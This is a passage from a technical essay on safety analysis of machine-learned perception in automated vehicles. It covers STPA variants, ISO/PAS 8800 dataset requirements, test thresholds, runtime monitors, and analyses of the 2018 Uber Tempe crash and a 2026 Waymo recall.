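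A rough calculation can connect such a UCA to the road. Suppose five layers each have a stride of 2, so that one cell of the final output corresponds to $S=2^5=32$ pixels across the image. Suppose also that the network needs a person to be at least one cell wide. With a focal length of $f=1200$ pixels and a person of width $W=0.5$ m, the greatest distance at which it can detect them is

$$Z_{\max}=\frac{fW}{S}=\frac{1200\times0.5}{32}\approx19\ \text{m}.$$

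The car in the dusk example needs 16 m to stop from 50 km/h on a dry road and 28 m on a wet one. The stride is therefore acceptable only if the street is dry. It also assumes that people face the car or turn their backs to it, since someone standing sideways may be only 0.3 m wide, which reduces the distance to about 11 m. Reducing the total stride to 16 would double both distances. (Real detectors often combine coarse and fine layers, so the limit is less sharp than this.)

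Layer-level UCAs can thus lead an analyst to assumptions about size and distance, and perhaps about speed if a layer combines several frames. But the analyst has to add the geometry in each case, because "the stride is too large" by itself describes only a design fault.

The same approach cannot find a dependence on clothing or shadows. Detectors B and S from the earlier comparison, one of which used outlines and the other shadows, could have the same layers, kernels and strides. Every UCA about those settings would apply equally to both. To distinguish them, an analyst would need a UCA such as "the layer does not pass on the outline when a person is in the image", and would first have to know that this layer handles outlines. The analyst could record that knowledge in DeepSTPA, but would have to get it from interpretability research or controlled tests.

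### How good is the evidence?

Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with ordinary STPA on their braking system, using a six-row qualitative table that they filled in themselves. They rated DeepSTPA higher for the depth and range of what it finds, but also rated it as more expensive and more difficult.

The table supports only the conclusion that analysts who add developers and layers to the diagram will write scenarios about them, and that ordinary STPA, which leaves those parts out, will not produce such scenarios. It does not show how many of the additional causes were real or whether another team would find them. The comparison also did not include a network with a known flaw for the analysts to find.

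Later work has adopted the idea behind DeepSTPA more than it has tested the method. Kou and colleagues' UniSTPA also includes development in the control structure, and *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied a process-oriented form of STPA to several AI case studies, but neither is an independent test of DeepSTPA. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) cite DeepSTPA as a way to analyse training and list STPA among four suitable methods for analysing datasets. They say STPA finds hazards that come from interactions, but warn that it depends on experts and produces so many scenarios that they are hard to prioritise. In their worked example, they derive tests from requirements and experience instead.

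The extra work could limit the method's use even if it works well. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) observes that developers of machine learning software seldom try to anticipate hazards, although methods such as STPA and FMEA are available. Teams that have never done an ordinary STPA are unlikely to start with a longer one.

### Following the data instead of the control actions

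In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) accept STPA for the vehicle as a whole but consider perception to be information processing, for which a model of data flows seems more appropriate. They therefore adapt HAZOP, which uses guidewords to look for deviations from intended operation.

They reviewed each standard guideword, dropped "before" and "after", and added "intermittent" for an object that appears, disappears and reappears. "No" now means that the system misses something relevant in the scene, and "other than" means that it classifies something wrongly. They are looking for what they call a hazardous internal system state, in which the system's model of the world differs significantly from the world. One of their examples is a Tesla that displayed the moon as an amber traffic light.

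This is a direct way to find wrong outputs, because analysts apply the words to the perception system's own output and don't have to argue about whether an object list is a control action. It is less successful at finding the causes of those outputs. Their tables for a camera-based lane-centring system contain 26 deviations, from unrecognised lane markings to a bend reported in the wrong direction. The tables list "incorrect interpretation of camera data" as a possible cause of all 26 and unspecified "environmental factors" as a possible cause of 14. These entries are as general as "inaccurate feedback" in an STPA, so an analyst would still have to come up with specific causes, such as the moon.

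The method can still inform development. According to Molloy and McDermid, the resulting safety requirements might change the network's architecture, its loss function or the choice of training data. In one good example, they recommend training on more places without straight lines and right angles, because convolutional networks can be susceptible to some of the same geometric illusions as people. The underlying assumption is that *the world is built like a city*, but it came from research on illusions, and none of the guidewords would have produced it.

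Like Qi and colleagues, they demonstrated their method on an example of their own, and they acknowledge that critics might say the problems it finds are obvious. They reply that such problems keep appearing in cars on the road. The two methods would probably work well together: guidewords would identify the wrong output, and development loops would help explain it.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

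ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) gives car makers a reason to analyse their data, whichever method they prefer. It adapts the two existing car safety standards to AI. It leaves hazard analysis of the whole vehicle to those standards, but has a chapter on data and another on the safety analysis of AI systems. A non-binding annex contains an example of STPA.

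*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists what ISO/PAS 8800 requires. Developers must define a lifecycle for their datasets, from collection to maintenance. During that lifecycle, they must look for insufficiencies in the data, their root causes, and ways they could violate a safety requirement. They must then write dataset requirements that prevent or mitigate the insufficiencies, and link these requirements to the AI system's safety requirements. They must also show that the chosen AI technology can meet its safety requirements.

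In DeepSTPA's terms, an insufficiency is a flaw in the process that the data team controls, and its root cause belongs in a loss scenario. A manufacturer could therefore use development loops to carry out the required analysis. But ISO/PAS 8800 leaves much to the individual project because, ISO explains, AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements on processes or products. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out another limitation, that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for the AI component.

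Hawkins works through the example of a road-sign detector for British roads. The developers list six features that could affect it: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, and how much a sign is obscured or damaged. They must collect samples of every viable combination. Their images come from Germany, so they remove signs that Britain does not use. They also find too few images with heavy rain, so they create synthetic ones. This is how the standard should work, with developers listing a feature such as rain, counting the images that include it and filling any gap.

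The example also shows that even a fairly short list of features can require many images. The six features have 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 levels, which give 1,728 combinations. If every combination were viable for each of the 43 classes of sign, covering each case once would take 74,304 images, but the whole collection has about 52,000.

Other decisions in the example bring in assumptions that are not on the list:

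- The German images come from a country that drives on the right, and road signs there mostly stand on that side. Removing foreign signs does not change where the remaining ones stand. A network could learn to expect them on the right, and none of the example's checks concerns this.
- The developers had too few signs warning of particular kinds of wildlife, so they merged them into one class. This balances the dataset, but it assumes that the car can treat all of these warnings alike.
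- Training starts from the weights of a network built for an autonomous truck, on the grounds that the driving scenes are similar enough. The truck's data team has thus influenced the new network without appearing anywhere in its development process.

The example is a simplified illustration, so these gaps are not a criticism of a real product. They suggest what a control structure could add to a checklist. An analyst who draws an arrow for every source of weights and images would have to include the truck's developers, and could then ask how high they mounted their camera.

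A dataset requirement can itself contain an environmental assumption. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a rule that annotated pedestrians may be at most 70% hidden. Their boundary tests accept a pedestrian who is 70.0% hidden and reject one who is 70.1% hidden. These tests verify that the dataset follows the rule, but not that a car can safely ignore anyone more than 70% hidden. If the STPA diagram includes the person who set the limit, analysts can ask what the limit was based on.

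### Which assumptions become easier to name

Data assumptions benefit most, since each one comes from a decision about collecting, sampling or labelling. The decision often leaves a trace, such as a route plan, a filter or a labelling guide, and the person who made it may still remember the reason. Analysts can also check many of these assumptions without using the network. If they suspect the dataset has no people in reflective clothing at night, they can search it. Stated assumptions benefit less, because engineers have already written them down, but tracing a figure such as the 70% limit to its author makes it easier to challenge.

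Current public datasets are little help to analysts here. Abbaspour and colleagues reviewed nine datasets, simulators and related works against the safety properties in ISO/PAS 8800. None provided explicit evidence of representativeness, which would require comparing the data with the conditions the car is meant to drive in. Manufacturers may keep better records of their own data, but an analyst who starts from a public dataset will often have no one to interview.

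Learned dependencies remain hard to identify. Nobody decided that obstacles in KITTI should have a dark edge where they touch the road, so interviews would not have revealed that MonoDepth needed one. Even so, fixing a data assumption can sometimes remove a dependency that nobody has identified. If the recording crews for detector S had told the analysts that they never worked on overcast days, engineers could have added images from dull weather, in which people have no clear shadows. Training would then have penalised a network that relied on shadows. This works only if engineers can record conditions in which the regularity fails. Almost every pedestrian in every dataset is standing on the ground, so the data team would find no gap to fill if a network relied on that.

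## Testing and monitoring the assumptions that the analysis names

A loss scenario might state that the training data contained few people in reflective clothing at night. To turn that statement into a test, an engineer needs a distance, a set of recordings and a pass mark, none of which the scenario provides directly. The documents written between the scenario and the test can also easily omit the reflective clothing.

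### From a loss scenario to a pass mark

For the tow-truck operator, a complete chain might look like this (with invented figures):

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unsafe control action | The driving system does not give the brake command when a person is in the lane ahead (UCA-1). |
| Loss scenario | At night, the object list omits a person in reflective workwear, although the sensors work. The training data contain few such people. |
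| Assumption about the network | The detector finds people in reflective workwear at night as often as it finds other people at the same distance. |
| Component requirement | At speeds up to 50 km/h, the object list includes a person in reflective workwear by the time the car is 35 m away. |
| Data requirement | The training data include such people at distances up to 80 m, standing, bending and kneeling, with headlights on the strips. |
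| Test subset | Recordings of such people on streets and nights that do not appear in the training data. |
| Acceptance threshold | The detector misses at most 0.2% of them, with 95% confidence. |

The 35 m consists of the 28 m that the car needs to stop on a wet road and 7 m for half a second of travel while the planner confirms the detection. The threshold comes from the earlier formula for harm, $H=\lambda m h$, with $m$ now standing for the whole miss rate in this condition. Suppose the company accepts one such injury per 100 million km, the car meets such a person in its path ten times per million km, and half of the misses end in injury. Then

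$$m\le\frac{H}{\lambda h}=\frac{0.01}{10\times0.5}=0.002.$$

If the car drives near roadworks and meets five times as many such people, the threshold falls to 0.04%. The threshold therefore depends on an environmental assumption about how often the condition occurs.

Few published analyses go through all these steps. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Hawkins, 2025) surveys the field and finds little work that derives safety requirements for learned components systematically or links them to the whole system.

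In an early exception, *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) started from the requirement that the car stop if someone is crossing. From this, they worked out that the detector must identify pedestrians 50 m away, miss each one in no more than one frame in five, and place them within 50 cm of their true position. They then wrote requirements for the data and checked a public dataset, JAAD, against them. The car was meant for British roads in daylight, but JAAD had no fog, no sunsets and nobody with an umbrella or a waterproof jacket.

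Most of the pedestrians in JAAD were also much closer than 50 m. A standard miss rate was 8% for unobstructed pedestrians 100 to 200 pixels tall and 47% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a 1.7 m person at 50 m would be about 41 pixels tall, smaller than anyone in that test. Tracing the requirement down to the data thus exposed several assumptions about the data. But the data requirements specified only a "sufficient range" of conditions, so a test engineer has no number to test against.

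### Numbers for a lane detector

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, supplied numbers. Their example is a camera-based system that keeps a car centred in its lane on a US highway at 31 m/s. They worked down from the hazard in stages:

- The *vehicle* must stay within its safe drivable area, with a failure probability below $10^{-8}$ per hour.
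- *Perception* must not misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row. When lane markings disappear, it may extrapolate them for at most 0.94 s.
- The *trained model* needs an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910 and a precision (the share of reported markings that are real) above 0.995.

Shahbeigi and colleagues recorded a justification for each link, so a developer who wants to relax the recall figure can see which vehicle requirement that would compromise. Some links are weaker than the precise figures suggest. One intermediate limit is that at most 79.8% of frames may contain no detected marking. This matches the calculation $0.798^{94}\approx6\times10^{-10}$ for 94 consecutive frames, which is right only if the frames are independent, but consecutive frames show almost the same piece of road. For misclassifications, they allowed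 for such correlation and calculated a required accuracy of 0.973. They then settled on 0.889, which permits about four times as many errors, citing other safeguards in the car and validation results.

The study states that these probabilities do not cover systematic failures, which is its most important point for environmental assumptions. A specific input, a blind spot or a gap in the data can make the model fail every time, and developers have to eliminate such failures instead of bounding them. For example, a network that depends on fresh lane paint could miss every marking on a kilometre of worn road and still have an accuracy above 0.889 over the whole test set.

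Shahbeigi and colleagues look for such failures by dividing the ODD into partial operational domains. They start with one set of conditions, such as sunshine, then add others, such as rain, and require the model to meet its performance requirements in each. Experts decide which attributes matter and record the ones they leave out. A loss scenario could give them a reason to include an attribute they would otherwise not consider, such as workwear. The researchers trained no model and left dataset requirements to later work, so the study shows how to write traceable requirements but not whether a network can meet them.

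### Test scenarios derived from STPA

Engineers can also derive a driving test directly from a loss scenario. For *The Science of Testing*, Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick, Birrell and colleagues interviewed 18 industry experts and argued that engineers should test how an automated vehicle fails instead of how it works. Khastgir then added a fifth step to STPA with colleagues including Thomas.

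*Systems Approach to Scenario Generation for Automated Driving System* (Khastgir, 2021) demonstrates the step on a driverless low-speed shuttle. In one UCA, the path planner does not brake when the shuttle is moving and an obstacle is in front of it. The planner's process model contains no obstacle because the obstacle classifier has not reported one. A possible cause is that all the sensor feeds are late by the same amount, so they agree with each other and the delay goes undetected.

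Engineers turn the parts of this account into test parameters. The context of the UCA gives the shuttle's speed and the obstacle's position, and the cause gives the length of the delay and the sensor feeds it affects. To get the pass criterion, they negate the false belief: the planner must register the obstacle in its path. This criterion is stricter than requiring the shuttle to stop, since a shuttle that stops only because the vehicle in front does would fail. (In an end-to-end network with no object list, engineers could check only whether the vehicle stops.)

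The shuttle's 12 control actions led to 70 UCAs, 250 parameters and more than 3,000 scenarios. These scenarios thoroughly vary what the analysts named, but the presentation gives no count of the defects the tests found. The worked example also has no parameter for what the obstacle looks like. If the scenarios do not specify clothing, every simulated pedestrian wears what the simulator's designers chose, and all 3,000 scenarios test the same clothing.

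Other work covers the routine parts of this process. *An automatic safety-based test case generation approach based on systems-theoretic process analysis* describes how to generate software tests from STPA results. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* specifies what a test case for an automated vehicle must contain, including its objective, inputs, steps, platform and expected result.

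### Changing only the clothing

A driving test can show that the car fails to detect the operator, but not that the clothing is the reason. To show that, engineers need an interventional test that changes only the clothing, like the one that would distinguish the outline detector from the shadow detector. There are three common ways to run such a test.

| Test | What a difference in detection can confirm | What may be unrealistic |
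|---|---|---|
| Simulation | That the whole driving system responds to the clothing, including whether the car brakes in time | The rendering of cloth, light and sensor noise |
| Edited images | That the network's output depends on the edited region | Traces of the edit, and effects of light that editing does not reproduce |
| Staged track test | That a real car with real sensors responds to the clothing | The dummy's shape and movement, the empty surroundings and the small number of runs |

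Reflective strips are hard to reproduce in simulation or edited images. They send light back towards its source, so they look very bright from a car with its headlights on and dull from the pavement. A simulator that treats them as white cloth would not reproduce this. If an engineer paints bright strips onto a photograph, the image keeps the exposure that the camera set for a scene without them, and it lacks the glare that real strips would produce in the lens. The network may then pass a test that it would fail on the road.

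With edited images, engineers can at least estimate the error that editing introduces. They take $n$ pairs of images that differ only in clothing. If the detector misses the person only in workwear in $b$ pairs, and only in plain clothes in $c$ pairs, the change in the miss rate is

$$\Delta=\frac{b-c}{n}.$$

With 400 pairs, $b=34$ and $c=6$, workwear seems to raise the miss rate by 7 percentage points. The engineers then use the same software to replace one plain jacket with another, which should make no difference. If this raises the miss rate by 5 points compared with the unedited images, the editing probably caused most of the original effect.

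A monitoring program can perform much worse in real conditions than in artificial ones. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested programs that check whether a camera image resembles the training data. The best program flagged almost every image with synthetic rain as unfamiliar, but missed about 35% of images taken in real rain. The synthetic images had drops on the lens, whereas the real ones showed a wet street. Tests with only the synthetic images would not have revealed the failures in real rain.

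A sensible order is to use edited images first to find out which features matter, then simulation to see how those features affect the car's braking, and finally a few track tests to check both. If the simulated car brakes for the dummy at 30 m and the real car brakes at 15 m, the engineers should correct the simulator before relying on the other few thousand simulated runs.

### How many encounters are enough

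The earlier calculation for 300 pairs of edited images works for any number $n$ of independent encounters without a miss. At 95% confidence, the upper bound $p$ on the miss rate satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 encounters, the bound is about 1%. A bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 encounters, and the 0.2% in the tow-truck example needs about 1,500. If the car meets such a person once every 100,000 km, it would have to drive 150 million km to collect those 1,500 encounters by chance. *A system safety assurance framework human vehicle interactions* cites a much larger estimate, more than 11 billion miles, for testing automated driving as a whole, and argues that the types of scenario matter more than the distance.

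A single miss in the 300 encounters raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. Engineers would probably then retrain the network. If they repeat the same 300 encounters and find no misses, the 1% bound no longer follows, because they have adjusted the network to those encounters.

The encounters must also be independent, and video frames are not. Suppose the 300 are frames from ten recordings, with $k=30$ frames each, and that results within a recording have a correlation of $\rho=0.9$. A common approximation for the effective number is

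$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}=\frac{300}{1+29\times0.9}\approx11.$$

Eleven encounters without a miss bound the miss rate at only about 24%.

Testing combinations of conditions takes many more encounters. The 18 triggering conditions from the Braunschweig pedestrian analysis form $18\times17/2=153$ pairs, so testing each pair in 300 encounters would take 45,900. Engineers could cut the total to about 3,060 by including six conditions in each encounter, which covers 15 pairs. However, some conditions cannot occur together, and after a miss the engineers would have to work out which of the six caused it.

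Showing that a condition is harmless takes these large numbers of encounters, but finding a severe dependency takes far fewer. If the detector misses 40% of people in some condition, the chance of at least one miss in ten encounters is $1-0.6^{10}$, or 99.4%. Ten encounters for each of the 153 pairs, 1,530 in all, would very likely reveal any given pair that bad. A team with a limited budget should test many named assumptions briefly before it tests one of them 3,000 times.

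### Detecting the unfamiliar while driving

Tests before release cover only staged conditions. While the car drives, an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector estimates how unfamiliar each input is, so in principle it can respond to a condition that nobody named.

Keser and colleagues built their monitor by passing the training images through a general vision model and fitting a probability density to the resulting features. The car treats a new image as unfamiliar if its density is below a threshold, set so that 95% of ordinary images pass. Their best version also passed 16% of images containing real road hazards, and between 2% and 8% of images of real fog, night and snow. Most of the older methods they tried did little better than guessing on the road hazards.

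They also tested whether networks made more errors on unfamiliar images. Three networks trained on European streets labelled the pixels of Indian street scenes. When the researchers kept only the most familiar quarter of the images, one network's score rose from 43.6% to 49.4%. The monitor therefore helped identify images that the network labelled less accurately, but a car cannot ignore three quarters of its camera images.

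Lidar monitors have similar limits. *ALOOD* (2026) compares the features of each detected object with descriptions of the known classes. When the method accepts 95% of known objects, it also accepts about 37% of unknown ones as known. Like a detector's own confidence, it covers only objects that the detector has found.

Rejecting unfamiliar inputs may also do little to prevent missed people. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026; a different Zimmermann from the openpilot study) tested several monitors that reject images in which a detector might miss someone. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of people. On the images that three standard OOD methods accepted, it found barely more, between 65.1% and 65.5%. A monitor trained on the detector's own past misses raised the figure to 84.5%. These were general photographs. On a separate set with bad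 weather, the gain was smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. A monitor trained on past misses may also fail to recognise kinds of misses that are absent from its training data.

A driving version of this approach is much less accurate so far. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) trained a monitor to predict from a lidar detector's activations whether the detector had missed a road user in a corridor ahead of the car. The chance that the monitor ranked a random frame with a miss above a random frame without one was 0.686 using single frames and 0.704 using four consecutive frames, where guessing gives 0.5. To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor also had to raise an alarm on 76% of the frames without one. Since 15% of all frames contained a miss, only about 18% of the alarms would be correct, so an alarm gives the planner very little new information. Ranking frames by the detector's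 own confidence was worse than guessing, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and therefore have higher top scores.

### Monitors for named assumptions

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats OOD detection as only one part of monitoring, which must also cover the sensors, the context, the flow of data and the model's outputs. STPA can help engineers decide what those other monitors should check.

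Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, derived monitors for a simulated emergency braking system from its loss scenarios. In one scenario, the braking controller applies the brakes but fails to update a status signal, so the speed controller keeps accelerating. They turned this into a rule that the status must not be zero while the car is decelerating hard. When they injected the fault, the gap to the obstacle shrank to 1.9 m, below the safe minimum of 2.4 m, but the monitor at the braking controller had detected the fault well before that. Monitors at the speed controller and on the network detected nothing, because those components were working correctly. In a second test, messages to the braking controller arrived late, and the network monitor responded first.

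The location of a monitor therefore matters, and the loss scenario indicates where to put it. But Gautham and colleagues injected faults into signals whose correct values they knew. None of their monitors checks a learned detector, whose correct output is unknown while the car is driving.

A monitor for the tow-truck scenario would need evidence from outside the camera network. The lidar check mentioned earlier could raise an alarm if lidar measures something taller than half a metre in the lane and the object list has no entry there for 0.3 seconds. A monitor could also slow the car near flashing amber lights at night, whether or not the camera network reports anyone. Both rules are easy to write once an analyst has named the scenario, and the amber-light rule works even if the clothing turns out not to matter.

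### Leading indicators

A monitor in the car responds within seconds, but some assumptions fail over months, for example when a city changes its workwear or a fleet expands into a new district. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) proposes that companies track such changes. She defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption has broken or become dangerously weak. The STPA handbook by Leveson and Thomas also has a chapter on the subject.

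The idea comes from a planning method that RAND, a research institute, developed for the US Army. Leveson's terms could apply to the tow-truck operator as follows:

- A *shaping action* keeps the assumption true. The company adds night recordings of workwear to the training data.
- A *hedging action* prepares for its failure. The car slows down near flashing amber lights.
- A *signpost* is a foreseeable change that triggers a planned response. When the fleet wins a contract for roads with night works, the engineers repeat the track tests before the first trip.
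- *Assumption checking* looks for changes that nobody planned. Each month, analysts review how far away the car was when it first detected each person in workwear.

Leveson chooses which assumptions to track by their vulnerability, meaning whether they could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, rather than by their probability of failing. She argues that probability estimates have often been badly wrong. A certain event involving the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries was expected once in 10 million flight hours but happened twice in the first 52,000. Her criterion is a good safeguard against dismissing reflective clothing as too rare to matter. It is less useful for ranking, because almost any assumption about what a network sees could plausibly fail. Engineers still need estimates like $\lambda$ and $m$ to decide which plausible failures to test first.

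Each indicator needs a link to an assumption and someone with a duty to act on it, and collecting more measurements is not enough without these. Leveson notes that before the loss of Columbia, NASA's shuttle programme was gathering 600 metrics a month, none of which helped to predict the accident. At the Bhopal chemical plant, an audit two years before the 1984 disaster had found many of the defects, but the company did not make sure that anyone fixed them.

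An indicator for learned perception can also fail because it relies on the component it is meant to check. If the car uses its own detector to count people in workwear, the count leaves out everyone the detector misses, and these misses make the monthly report look better. The count has to come from another source, such as lidar, reports from road crews or people who review a random sample of recordings.

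### Starting from the misses

The methods so far mostly test assumptions that an analyst has named. Engineers can also start from a network's errors and work back to the conditions behind them. In an automatic search for weak subsets, a program runs the detector on labelled images and uses a general vision model to group people who look alike. It then ranks the groups by miss rate, and an engineer examines the worst. One group might consist of people in dark coats in front of dark walls, or of people who share something that nobody can describe. In either case, engineers can collect more images like those in the group.

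This search can find an assumption that no analyst would have written down, but only if the labelled images include people who violate it. The search also produces false leads. Suppose the detector's true miss rate is 5% for every group of people, and the program examines 1,000 groups of 50. About three groups will show a miss rate of 16% or more by chance, so engineers need to check each finding on new images.

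Programs can also search a simulator for situations that lead to a crash. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews such methods and describes the number of possible scenarios as virtually infinite. The search can vary only what the simulator can represent, so it doesn't solve the problem of the single jacket.

Mining fleet logs avoids this problem because real people choose their own clothes. If a car first detects a person at 12 m on an open road, that person must have been visible at 30 m, and a program can label the earlier frames as misses. The program can also search for hard braking, disagreements between camera and lidar, or people whom a larger network detects when it processes the recordings later. If a car encountered one person in reflective workwear at night per 100,000 km, Waymo's 170 million driverless miles would include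 about 2,700 such encounters, more than any track programme is likely to stage.

For a fleet of that size, log mining is probably the better way to discover what a network depends on. But STPA can be used before a fleet exists, when the first encounter could be fatal. It also connects misses to hazards. A program that ranks groups by miss rate may put people behind fences first, while analysts using STPA can direct attention to people in the lane. The control structure also shows which misses the logs cannot contain. If nothing in the car registered a person and there was no collision, the log looks like that of an uneventful drive.

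Having two lists from different methods also helps engineers estimate how much both have missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in this way, by comparing two independent catches. If STPA leads to $n_1$ confirmed conditions, a search of the data finds $n_2$, and $k$ are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N\approx\frac{n_1n_2}{k}.$$

If STPA finds 12 conditions and the data 15, with six in common, the estimated total is 30. The two lists together contain 21, so about nine conditions would remain unknown. The true total is probably higher, because both methods easily find obvious conditions such as rain, which makes the overlap larger than it would be if the lists were independent.

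## Two road failures as tests of the method

Accidents are another way to check a list of assumptions, because each one reveals at least one condition the list should have included. Two American cases have public records detailed enough to use. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and in 2026 Waymo twice recalled its robotaxis for driving into closed freeway lanes. Loss scenarios are easy to write in hindsight, so these cases are a fair test only if somebody could have named the condition beforehand.

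### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

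The car was travelling at about 70 km/h. Investigators used its recorded data to reconstruct how the software had classified Herzberg, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* sets out the sequence.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects her outside the car's path. |
| 5.2 | Other | Lidar detects an object, and the system predicts that it will stay still. |
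| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | The prediction switches between standing still and moving along the next lane. |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | The system predicts that it will stay still, then that it will move along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | Other | The object is partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around it. |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | The object is on a collision course. The system holds back its response for one second. |
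| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car begins to slow gently and sounds an alert. |

Smart Cities Dive included "pedestrian" among the labels, but according to the NTSB passage quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News, the system never accurately classified her as a pedestrian.

The changes of label did more harm than any single wrong label. According to *Blind Spot*, the system reset its tracking each time the label changed. To estimate how fast something is moving, a tracker needs at least two positions:

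$$v\approx\frac{x_t-x_{t-\Delta}}{\Delta}$$

After a reset, the tracker has only one recorded position, so it can't calculate the speed of a person walking steadily towards the lane. At a walking pace of 1.4 m/s, Herzberg would have covered about 3.6 m in the last 2.6 seconds, roughly the width of a lane. A tracker that had kept her earlier positions could have predicted this movement however it classified her.

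The car had room to stop for most of that time. With the 0.3 s delay and 8 m/s² deceleration used in the earlier examples, it needed about 29 m to stop. It was about 109 m away when radar first detected her, 50 m away when the label changed to "bicycle", and 23 m away when the system determined that a collision was imminent. Even then, full braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 35 km/h. But according to *Blind Spot*, Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, which left the operator to avoid the crash. The operator was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019).

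### Which assumption failed in Tempe

The unsafe control action is a version of UCA-1: *the driving system does not give the brake command when a person on foot is crossing towards its lane* [H-1]. A loss scenario for it might read:

Radar and lidar detect the person. The software repeatedly changes the person's label and discards the tracking history each time. The design does not account for people who cross outside a crosswalk, so the system does not predict a path across the road. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, its process model contains no object expected to enter the lane.

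The environmental assumption is that *people on foot cross the road only at crosswalks*. It fits the report's three categories rather awkwardly. The design left out jaywalkers, so the assumption was not stated, at least in the public record, and it was not necessarily in the training data either. An engineer could have found it by asking which paths the software can predict for a pedestrian in each location. The reset rule also depends on the assumption that an object with a new label is a new object, which anyone who could read the software could have found.

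The learned part of the failure is much less clear. The label alternated between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", which shows that classification was unstable but not what it depended on. A plausible guess is that the training data contained few examples of people pushing bicycles across a road at night. To confirm this, engineers would have to search that data, or replay the recording with the bicycle edited out and see whether the label settles on "pedestrian".

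So perception, prediction and the response all contributed to the Tempe crash. I would be wary of citing it as a pure failure of learned perception, because software that kept the tracking history and braked for anything moving into the lane could have handled all of those wrong labels.

### Was the condition already known in 2018?

Jaywalking was a known hazard before the crash. In October 2017, five months earlier, Waymo published a safety report listing situations its cars had to handle, including pedestrians in the road away from intersections and crosswalks. Any driver could have named the same hazard. An STPA that identified jaywalking in 2017 would therefore have been correct, but only weak evidence for the method.

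The STPA analyses of automated driving described earlier offer no better test. The lane-change study by Abdulkhaleq and colleagues dates from 2018 and concerns a highway system, and the pedestrian analysis by Graubohm and colleagues came five years after the crash. Fortune reports that Uber's test unit had no formal safety plan and no separate safety division, so it is unlikely that Uber had an unpublished STPA.

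STPA might have exposed the reset rule, which no list of road conditions would include. Thomas's prompts for a false process model include values that the controller never updates or updates too late. An analyst who worked through them with Uber's engineers in 2017 could well have asked what happens to a predicted path when the label changes. This judgement is made in hindsight, though, and can't be tested.

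Hindsight also affects Uber's account of its repair. The company told the NTSB that its later software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. At 70 km/h, a car covers about 78 m in four seconds, which is ample room to stop. The result shows that the failure was repairable, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because the engineers knew which recording it had to pass.

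### CAST, the counterpart for accidents

Leveson has a separate method for looking backwards, called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), and published a handbook for it in 2019. It uses the same accident model as STPA, but the analysts start from a loss that has already occurred:

1. They collect the basic facts of the accident, including the hazard and the constraint that should have prevented it.
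2. They draw the control structure that was meant to enforce the constraint, up to managers and regulators.
3. For each controller they work out what it did, what it should have done, and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time.
4. They look for flaws that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication or a weak safety culture.
5. They recommend changes and a way to check that these have worked.

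The question "why did it seem reasonable" in step 3 guards against hindsight. For Tempe, it moves the analysis beyond the operator's phone. The developers held back the car's emergency response because they expected a person to take over. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Each decision made some sense if the other safeguard was sound, but the unit had no safety division responsible for noticing that both were getting weaker.

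CAST therefore exposes the assumption that *the operator is watching the road and can react within about a second*, which a study of perception alone would miss. This assumption is about a person inside the car, not the environment, but the missing provision for jaywalkers was fatal only because this assumption was also false. Neither CAST nor STPA can show what the classifier relied on. Analysts would still need to experiment on the network to find that out.

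### Waymo's closed lanes

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo's filing with the road safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), describes 13 events and mentions others. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into pre-planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

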